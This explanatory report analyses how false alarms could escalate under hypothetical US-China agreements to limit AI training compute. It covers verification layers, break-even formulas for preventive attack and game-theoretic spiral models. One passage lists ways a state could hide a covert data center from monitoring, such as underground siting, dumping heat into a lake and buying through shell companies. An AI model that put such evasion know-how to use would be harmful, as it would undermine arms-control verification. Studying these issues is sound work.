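# False alarms and escalating suspicion under agreements to limit AI computing power

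## What a compute agreement would limit and how it would be checked

A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit or declare large uses of computing power for AI. Computing power, or compute, is usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip carries out) or in numbers of specialised chips. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several such agreements, most of them out of fear that a race to build more powerful AI will end in catastrophe. None is in force. Participation by the United States and China would matter most. Any future agreement would depend on each side checking the other, and the checks would sometimes wrongly indicate covert training, meaning the secret training of an AI model in breach of the agreement. Such an error could lead to an accusation, sanctions or, at the extreme, an attack.

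Suppose the United States and China have signed such an agreement. An American analyst studying satellite images of an inland Chinese province finds a building of about 2,000 square meters with a row of cooling towers beside it. China has declared no data center there. A utility record that American intelligence has obtained shows the site drawing about 10 megawatts day and night.

The cooling towers in the image and the heavy, steady load in the power record both fit a data center of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that lets analysts compare clusters built from different chips.) *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, assesses this kind of evidence. Cooling towers are unusual on a building this small. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about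 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The power record is weaker evidence of an AI facility, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw a heavy, steady load. Even if the building is a data center, neither the image nor the power record shows what its chips are computing.

### Why the proposals limit compute

Computing power is easier to monitor than trained models because it takes large amounts of chips, electricity and cooling, and only a few companies make the chips. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and carry across a border on a drive, and the building where it is stored shows no sign of it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that turns them into AI accelerators, three firms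 make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Counting under a hardware-based agreement can therefore begin at a small number of places.

People worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a limit that covers dangerous models this year will miss some later unless the parties keep lowering it.

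The proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which give numbers: a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last column of the table below is a rough calculation that assumes each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

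| Proposal | Training banned above | Licensing or monitoring from | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. The strictest of these limits would have outlawed models that companies were already selling, while the loosest would have allowed runs a hundred times larger than any at the time. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also cap how fast a cluster may compute, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively, or very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. Scher and colleagues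 would start monitoring at 16 H100s, or about two servers.

The compute limit determines what inspectors have to look for. To exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a cheater would need something like 100,000 H100s and the power supply of a small town. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

### The three tasks of checking

Most methods in the literature serve one of three purposes: watching the data centers a state has declared, tracking new chips so that they end up in declared data centers, and finding undeclared sites.

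At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are and have to establish what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors have continuing access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras film them, and instruments outside the chips measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun a workload that the operator says it ran and compare the results. If doubts remain, they can have the power cut and confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this regime as technically sufficient, but that is more a working assumption than a finding, since they concede that some parts are unfinished. False alarms would arise here too, for example from a broken camera or a rerun that fails to match for an innocent reason, but the suspicion would concern a known building with inspectors already inside.

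Tracking new chips means following each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data center, and presuming that any transfer outside the system is forbidden. The concentration of suppliers helps most with this kind of check. There are so few plants that, in the worst case, the parties could close them to halt production. China's effort to build its own chip industry complicates tracking, which would then need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as at TSMC and its suppliers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the low number of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip to China developing its own, and judged the Chinese "probably many years behind".

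Customs records are another way to track chips, but a surge in imports can have an innocent cause. Wasil and colleagues write that a sudden surge in a region's chip imports, far beyond what its declared sites need, would indicate non-compliance. However, a firm that expects a tariff or an export ban will also stockpile chips, which would produce much the same import figures.

Finding hidden sites is the hardest of these jobs, and it includes checking the hypothetical building. States do much of this work through national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection. These need no permission from the state being observed. Wasil and colleagues list infrared images that pick up waste heat, estimates of electricity use, customs and financial records, and insiders willing to talk. They also list ways a state could evade each method. It could put the data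 center underground, pump its heat into a lake, place it inside a power plant where a large flow of electricity is normal, or buy through shell companies.

If new chips were tracked perfectly from the first day, the search would only have to cover chips that already existed when the agreement began. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Many of these presumably belong to small companies that never had a reason to publish what they own, so a chip that is unaccounted for has not necessarily been hidden.

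A site's size matters more than anything else in this search. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs heavy water-cooled equipment that stands out on a small building. A site of 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search is the first task to become unworkable as limits fall, and that a determined state might hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

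### False alarms and missed violations

In this report, an alarm is any signal that the checking system or an intelligence agency treats as possible evidence of a violation. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm when no violation has taken place. The analyst has one if the building in the inland province is a chemical plant. A missed violation, or false negative, is a real violation that raises no alarm or whose alarm someone dismisses. This happens if the building is a secret training site and her supervisor files it as a chemical plant.

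With a given set of instruments, reducing false alarms increases the number of missed clusters, and vice versa. If an analyst reports only small buildings with cooling towers, she will flag few innocent sites but miss every cluster small enough for air-cooled chillers. If she also reports buildings with those chillers, she will find some of the smaller clusters but also flag a great many hospitals and supermarkets.

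Adding a second source of evidence helps, but how much depends on how the two are combined. Suppose two sensors each miss 20% of real sites and each raise an alarm at 5% of innocent ones (the figures are invented). If one alarm is enough to act on, the pair misses only 4% of real sites (0.2 × 0.2), but false alarms rise to almost 10% of innocent ones. If action requires both alarms, false alarms fall to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), but missed sites rise to 36%. Layering many imperfect methods, a familiar recommendation that Wasil and colleagues compare to slices of Swiss cheese, therefore reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, unless the parties also agree on how much corroboration an accusation needs.

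The arithmetic also assumes that the sensors err independently, but two readings of the same building are often wrong for the same reason. A chemical plant, for example, can have cooling towers and run all night, so the satellite image and the power record would both wrongly suggest a data center. An analyst who counted them as two separate confirmations would be overconfident.

Writers on compute agreements have paid far more attention to missed violations than to false alarms. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are "early" and "reliable", and by "reliable" they mean that a violation would very likely be detected. A system that raised false alarms every week could meet that standard. Koopmanschap and Barten define success for each task similarly: no monitored site breaks the rules, and every chip above the threshold comes under control. Neither definition limits false alarms.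 This emphasis is understandable because these writers regard a single successful violation as a possible catastrophe. But it means that most of the pressure on the system will be toward greater sensitivity, and falling compute limits would add to that pressure.

### From signal to counter-response

A false alarm on an analyst's screen becomes dangerous only if several people act on it in turn.

The process begins with a signal, here the image and the power record. Analysts then assess how likely a violation is and decide how much doubt to report to their superiors. They may ask for another satellite pass or drop the matter. Otherwise, political leaders decide whether to make an accusation, and whether to do so privately or publicly. They might privately ask China what the building is. A formal accusation might come with a demand for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection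 of a site that another party suspects.

The response is what the accusing state does if the answer doesn't satisfy it. It could impose sanctions, abandon the limit and start a large training run of its own, or sabotage the site by cyberattack. The most extreme response is a preventive attack, which uses force to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage rather than to answer an attack already under way.

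The accused state responds last, and it can make matters worse even if it is innocent. It may refuse inspectors because the plant holds commercial or military secrets unrelated to AI. It may disperse its legitimate data centers to protect them from bombing, which looks like an attempt to hide them. The accuser takes these moves as confirmation and hardens its position. A suspicion spiral is a sequence like this, in which each side's defensive reaction looks to the other like evidence of hostile intent.

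The sequence can stop at any step, and the main dispute is over how often it would. The technical literature barely covers this question. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation, and Wasil and colleagues leave the choice of a proportionate response to future work.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

By the end of 2026, the United States and China were holding talks about AI, but not about limiting compute. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two delegations discussed guardrails and a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they also agreed there to open new talks on AI safety. Officials held the first session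 in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

The arrangement became regular during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried the speech, also reported that Donald Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

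The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump spoke against global regulation of AI. A day later, RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reported that Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures. Bessent gave the only specific result, saying that both leaders had accepted that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work.

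Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent, AsiaOne reported. The United States imposes these export controls by itself, and China has not accepted them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counts AI chips among the large disputes still open between the two governments, with another meeting expected in Miami in December. Nothing the two governments had announced by early December would cap a training run or require either side to declare a data center or admit an inspector to one.

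## The case that false alarms would make an agreement dangerous

Suppose the analyst's report on the building in the inland province reaches the president, and the building really is a chemical plant. On the most pessimistic view of compute agreements, the president might order an attack on it and have a defensible reason. The argument is that a covert lead in AI might be decisive, the evidence of a covert project will be ambiguous, and a government that waits for better evidence may lose its chance to act. Various writers hold one or another of these premises, mostly when discussing an open AI race, but no one seems to hold all three and apply them to false alarms under an agreement.

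### The three premises

The fear of a decisive lead usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, told a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, states the premise from the Chinese side. If the United States alone had superintelligence, China's leaders would expect the Communist Party to fall or China to stop being a great power. (The review collects the best reasons for and against this premise without endorsing them all.)

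An agreement could raise these stakes. If everyone else has stopped at a low compute limit, a cheater can pull ahead with a fairly small cluster, and the side that complied has no large project with which to respond.

Even monitoring at declared sites would produce ambiguous evidence. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has designed a system in which devices on a data center's cables record its network traffic. Inspectors receive only hashes, short codes computed from the data, and later have a random sample of the data checked against them. A mismatch could mean cheating, but Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that it could also come from a cosmic ray flipping one bit or from software misjudging an unusual case.

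The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of essays (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that ambiguity is the main danger of the whole period before AGI, because states will not know what their rivals have or intend. She concludes that faster and more open development might be safer. A compute agreement would instead slow development, since its purpose is to lengthen the period before AGI.

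The third premise is that bombing the building after training has finished may achieve very little, because a trained model is easy to copy and move. A government that expects the finished model to improve itself quickly would see even less point in a late attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND report which found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect "rapid changes and durable ...".

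Some people in Washington already want the government to think through such an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Stokes describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, goes further and makes the threat of sabotage the basis of a deterrence regime.

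### The break-even belief

A short calculation shows how the premises combine. Let p be the president's estimate of the probability that a covert project exists and will succeed unless someone stops it. Let L be the loss if it succeeds, C the loss from attacking, and q the probability that an attack on a real project works.

If the president does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If the president attacks, the country pays C for certain. It also still suffers L if the project is real and the attack fails, which adds p(1 − q)L. Attacking is the better choice when

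C + p(1 − q)L < pL,

which simplifies to p > C / (qL). The break-even belief is therefore

p* = C / (qL).

As an invented example, suppose a country would lose 10 units by attacking and 500 if a covert project succeeded, and an attack has an even chance of working. Then p* = 10 / (0.5 × 500) = 4%, so a president who thought the building 95% likely to be innocent would still attack it. The table below varies only the feared loss.

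| Feared loss L | Break-even belief p* |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% |

The evidence against the building is the same in every row. As the feared loss approaches everything the government cares about, p*, the probability of a violation at which it would act, approaches zero, and almost any alarm is enough to make it act. Better sensors help only if they can lower the government's estimate of that probability below p*, which is very hard when p* is a fraction of a percent.

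A low-cost attack also lowers the threshold. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that some ways of attacking AI targets cost the attacker very little and can be tempting even when they will probably fail. If a cyberattack costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of working, the threshold is p* = 1 / (0.1 × 500) = 2%. On this reasoning, false alarms would lead to sabotage more readily than to bombing.

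### What the formula leaves out

A cost of 10 against a loss of 500 makes an attack on a nuclear-armed country look like a minor expense. The formula needs a term for retaliation. Let r be the chance that the attack starts a general war and W the loss from that war. The break-even belief becomes

p* = (C + rW) / (qL).

Suppose such a war would be as bad as losing to the covert project, so that W is also 500. A 10% risk of war then raises the threshold from 4% to 24%. A 25% risk raises it to 54%, and if the risk is 48% or more, no amount of evidence would justify the attack. Weak evidence is also no longer enough when the stakes are higher. If L and W are both 5,000, a 10% risk of war gives a threshold of about 20%, where the simple formula gave 0.4%. The alarming result depends on treating the rival's success as far worse than a war with the rival, and I see little reason for a government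 to think that about a nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons are also relevant to L. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI probably could not give a state high confidence of destroying a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a first strike, and that a perfect missile defense would be even harder to achieve. A country with such an arsenal could respond to coercion by raising the risk of nuclear use, even if its rival had a large lead in AI. Stokes, writing for CNAS, reaches a compatible conclusion, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

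If L is uncertain, the president should use its average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a covert lead would mean a loss of 500 and a 90% chance that it would mean a loss of 20. The average is 68, and even with no risk of war the break-even belief rises to 29%. But the president could just as easily overestimate L. Mueller's main point is that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a president who is wrongly certain of a decisive loss will act as if the break-even belief were 4%.

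The formula also considers only attacking now and never attacking, but a government could wait. Suppose the president thinks there is a 10% chance that the covert project is real. With the original numbers, attacking now has an expected loss of 35 and never attacking has an expected loss of 50. The president could instead spend a month finding out for certain, and attack only if the project is real. If the delay reduces the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 40%, waiting has an expected loss of 31, the lowest of the three. Attacking now is better only if the delay would reduce that chance to below 32%.

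At the 4% threshold, waiting a month is better unless it would reduce the attack's chance of success to 2% or less. A month of investigation would rarely settle the matter completely, so waiting is less valuable than in this example. But the weaker the evidence, the more the case for attacking depends on the opportunity disappearing almost immediately.

That is hard to believe of the building in the inland province. A site of its size would need about a month to match the largest training runs of 2024, and about eight years to reach the loosest of the proposed limits. Better training methods could shorten the time to a dangerous model, perhaps by a lot. A government that feared such a secret breakthrough would have reason to hurry, but it could not use satellite images or power records to find out whether one had happened.

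The invented numbers can also be checked against how the United States and China behave now. They imply that either government should attack once it sees more than a 4% chance of the other gaining a decisive lead. Both countries are openly building advanced AI, yet neither has bombed the other's data centers. Their leaders may be holding back because they doubt that AI would be decisive, fear retaliation, or expect to keep up by racing. An agreement would weaken only the last reason, because a country that complies would have to withdraw before it could race again.

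RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of a preventive war over AGI low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same two conclusions. An attack on a suspected covert site would usually be meant to prevent a monopoly, which is the less likely of the two motives.

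However, the RAND framework does not account for false alarms. Clark quotes its four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to L, q and C. The framework omits the probability that the rival's project exists, presumably because nobody doubts it in an open race. Under an agreement, that probability would be the main point in dispute.

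An agreement would also remove some obstacles to attack that exist in a race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The researcher also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one. A compute limit would provide a threshold, and a country attacking a single covert site would have one target instead of hundreds, but the doubt about intelligence would remain.

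### The security dilemma and the spiral model

The scenario so far does not include the accused state's reactions, which matter because they change what the accuser believes. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of how this happens.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that even when states want only to be safe, many of the things each does to protect itself make the others less secure. The problem is worse when attack is easier than defense or when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and it is worst when both are true.

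Some protective measures that would be harmless in an open AI race would look suspicious under a compute agreement. The RAND report that Clark quotes recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that an attacker could not cripple a country's AI work with a few strikes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and their strategy does not involve restricting the pace of AI. This is sensible advice in a race, and Mueller observes in his chapter that most such measures add little offensive power that could frighten a rival. But under an agreement, dispersing data centers can look like hiding them, so the best defense against a preventive attack would make the defender look as if it were cheating.

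Jervis called the resulting process the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A state's leaders know they mean no harm, and they assume everyone else knows it too. When a rival arms itself or hides something, they conclude that it must be hostile, since it has nothing to fear from them. They respond with measures of their own. The rival's leaders reason the same way about those measures, and each side ends up more certain that the other is hostile. Jervis also emphasized how readily people fit new evidence to what they already believe.

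The effect on p can be large. Suppose the president gives the covert project a 4% chance of being real, demands an inspection, and is refused. Suppose also that guilty states refuse 90% of the time and innocent states refuse 60% of the time, because they have other secrets to protect. By Bayes' rule, the refusal should raise the 4% to about 6%. But a president who assumes that innocent states refuse only 10% of the time will raise it to 27%, which is above the 24% threshold for an attack with a 10% risk of war. The difference between 6% and 27% comes entirely from the president's failure to see why an innocent state might refuse.

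Jervis thought that some conflicts fit the spiral model and others fit what he called the deterrence model, in which the danger is that an aggressor will take a concession for weakness. Firmness is the right policy against an aggressor but makes a spiral worse. Which model fits depends on what the other side wants, and the accuser doesn't know that after an ambiguous alarm. The spiral model therefore gives no general reason to ignore alarms, but it does suggest that an accuser will underestimate how frightened an innocent state may be.

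### Two players who copy each other

Game theorists study a simple version of the same process, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states each choose whether to comply with the agreement or breach it. If both comply, each gets 3 points, and if both breach, each gets 1. If only one breaches, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both states follow tit-for-tat, complying in the first round and then copying the other's last move. If each always sees the other's moves correctly, both comply forever and each gets 3 points a round.

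Now suppose each state occasionally misreads the other. If A mistakes B's compliance for a breach, A breaches in the next round, while B, which saw A comply, keeps complying. In the round after that, B breaches in response to A's breach, and A goes back to complying because B had complied. They keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. If that mistake is to overlook a breach, both return to compliance, but if it is another false alarm, both breach every round until a further mistake leads one of them to comply.

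If misreadings in the two directions are equally likely, each state in the long run complies half the time, independently of the other. All four combinations of moves are therefore equally common, so both states comply in only a quarter of rounds and the average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Any error rate above zero leads to this result, and the rate affects only how long the decline takes. If each state misreads 1% of moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

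Under an agreement, the two kinds of error would probably not be equally common. Let f be the chance that a state mistakes compliance for a breach (a false alarm), and m the chance that it mistakes a breach for compliance (a missed violation). In the long run, each state complies in a fraction m / (f + m) of rounds, and both comply in a fraction (m / (f + m))² of rounds.

| False alarms (f) | Missed violations (m) | Rounds in which both comply | Average payoff |
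|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 25% | 2.25 |
| 5% | 20% | 64% | 2.76 |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 1.47 |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

When states always retaliate, better detection of real violations makes things worse. Each retaliation is a real violation that prompts another, and the exchange ends only when one side misses a violation. If neither side ever misses one, the first few false alarms permanently destroy the agreement. Most writers on compute agreements want a system that misses almost nothing, but in this model such a system is safe only if the parties also stop copying each other's last move.

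The model exaggerates in some ways, because real governments can ask questions before they retaliate and can respond with something milder than a full breach. It also cannot represent a war, so it is best taken as a model of how an agreement might break down. Cankaya has the same danger in mind. He writes that if inspectors treat every technical bug as a deliberate violation, the agreement "will quickly collapse under false positives". He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, but he predicts the end of the agreement, not an attack.

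### Forgiveness and its price

The usual remedy is to forgive an apparent breach now and then. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis to compare strategies for dealing with random errors. Generous tit-for-tat, which does this, did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. A contrite player that breaches by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating.

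Contrition works poorly for false alarms. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, where the player at fault can know that it made a mistake. A state that retaliates after a false alarm thinks it was in the right, so it sees no reason for contrition. Generosity avoids this problem because a state can forgive an apparent breach without knowing whether it was real. If two states each misread 1% of compliant moves as breaches and 1% of breaches as compliance, and each forgives one apparent breach in three, they both comply in about 96% of rounds and average 2.98 points.

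A cheater can exploit forgiveness. Against strict tit-for-tat, a state that breaches once and then returns to compliance gains 2 points in the first round and loses 3 in the next. If the other side forgives one time in three, the expected loss falls to 2 and the cheater breaks even. If it forgives more often than that, the cheater gains on average from occasional breaches. More generally, *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) reports that the strategies that do best under noise tend to be the most forgiving, and that they are also easier to exploit. Raising the reward for cooperation makes a forgiving strategy easier to sustain.

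Cankaya sees the same difficulty in compute monitoring. The risk of detection deters a state less if it knows it can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction. He proposes testing the equipment beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces, and agreeing on a procedure in which the operator discloses more and more until both sides can attribute the anomaly to error or to malice. He leaves the design of that procedure open.

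How forgiving a state can safely be depends on how much harm one missed violation would do. In the repeated game, a player who misses a breach loses a few points and can make them up later. If a single covert project could make a country lose nearly everything, as the first premise holds, letting even one real breach pass might be fatal. A government that believed this would be reluctant to forgive anything, and in the repeated game the unforgiving players are the ones a false alarm can trap in retaliation.

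## The case that monitoring would reduce dangerous suspicion

Without an agreement, an American analyst would still see the cooling towers and steady electrical load of the building in the inland province, and her superiors would still wonder what China was training. But they would have no list of declared sites to check and no right to ask for an inspection. Supporters of monitoring therefore argue that the false alarms of an agreement should be weighed against the suspicion that rivals already feel, because the two governments are unlikely to trust each other in either case. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes their hope that joint regulation would let both countries take the time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other was cutting corners and racing ahead.

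### What rivals can learn on their own

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find that a state can learn the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investments in chips and power, without the rival's help, for example through satellite images and spying. These methods do not reliably reveal what the chips are computing, so Harack and colleagues consider them of limited use for checking rules about computation.

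Even estimates of size are rough. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations accounted for nearly 300,000. That many chips would fill between 29 and 160 buildings like the analyst's. Many of them may be doing ordinary commercial work, but the range is wide enough that an official who fears a secret project can easily suppose that some of them are running one.

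Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, a small fraction of what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled.

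### What agreed checks would add

An agreement would give states kinds of evidence that espionage alone does not provide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips over several months. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips that log what they run, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Intelligence is the layer a state can most readily use without its rival's consent, but Baker and colleagues note that it is also more adversarial and harder for third parties to verify. An accuser with only secret sources may therefore be unable to persuade anyone else, and the accused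 may never learn what it has to rebut.

Extra layers of monitoring can calm an accuser when they find nothing. Suppose each layer raises an alarm at 60% of real covert sites and 5% of innocent ones, and an analyst initially gives a building a 10% chance of being covert (all three figures are invented). An alarm from intelligence alone raises that chance to 57%. If the other five layers have also examined the building and raised no alarm, the chance drops to under 2%, below the initial 10%.

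Monitoring would reduce suspicion of the building in the inland province by less than this. A device on a cable at a declared data center records nothing about a building somewhere else, though Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, including the absence of hidden data centers. If only the whistleblower program and the interviews could have exposed the site, the lack of any report from them would lower the 57% to 19%. Those two layers need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

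The hardware is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. An agreement signed in a hurry would start with the weaker tools, which are the most likely to leave an accuser unsure whether the other side cheated.

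Chinese and Western researchers are at least working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation. They discuss approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and talks with the authorities and companies concerned.

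Monitoring might be useful even without a cap on compute. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Each side would get early warning of what the other was doing, and both could continue to develop AI. Daley thinks this bargain is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, false alarms would be most frightening, but the case for monitoring would also be weakest, because the country ahead would have little reason to give warning.

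Daley also doubts that better instruments always reduce suspicion. Records that show whether a training run was legal can also reveal how a laboratory works and how quickly a country could mobilize its chips. A state that fears such disclosures will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand intrusive checks. Daley proposes monitoring that lets the inspected state see what each instrument has collected and disclosed, but concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government.

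### Why a small covert project might not be an emergency

If covert training could achieve little in a year, a government would not have to respond to an alarm within days. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, developed this argument in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI from around 2030. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) an estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips.

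The scenario assumes that a covert project would have roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total at the time of about 200 million. That is still 50 times the size of the analyst's building. The project could be larger, since the scenario's median estimate of what a competent Chinese effort could divert, before allowing for the chance of detection, is 1.5 million.

The authors estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute would make progress about 6 times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of them put a covert project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the same relationship holds that far down, the project would take about 14 years to make a year of progress at the old pace, or between 6 and 22 years across the authors' range. Alexander similarly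 estimates somewhat over a decade.

On these numbers, the president could spend a month finding out what the building was and lose around 1% of the time the project needed. That delay would hardly reduce the chance of stopping a real project, so the argument for attacking on weak evidence would be much weaker. But the president would not know when the project had begun, and if the alarm came in its twelfth year rather than its first, there might not be enough time to investigate and still stop it.

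The same author estimated a chance of around 10% that a covert project would overtake top human experts undetected before 2040. That figure is low partly because someone might discover the project first, so it understates the danger from a site that a government has discovered and then left alone. The forecast also assumes no great leap in efficiency. A critic suggested that a brain-like design might need far less compute, and one reply was that people had long looked for such designs without success. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

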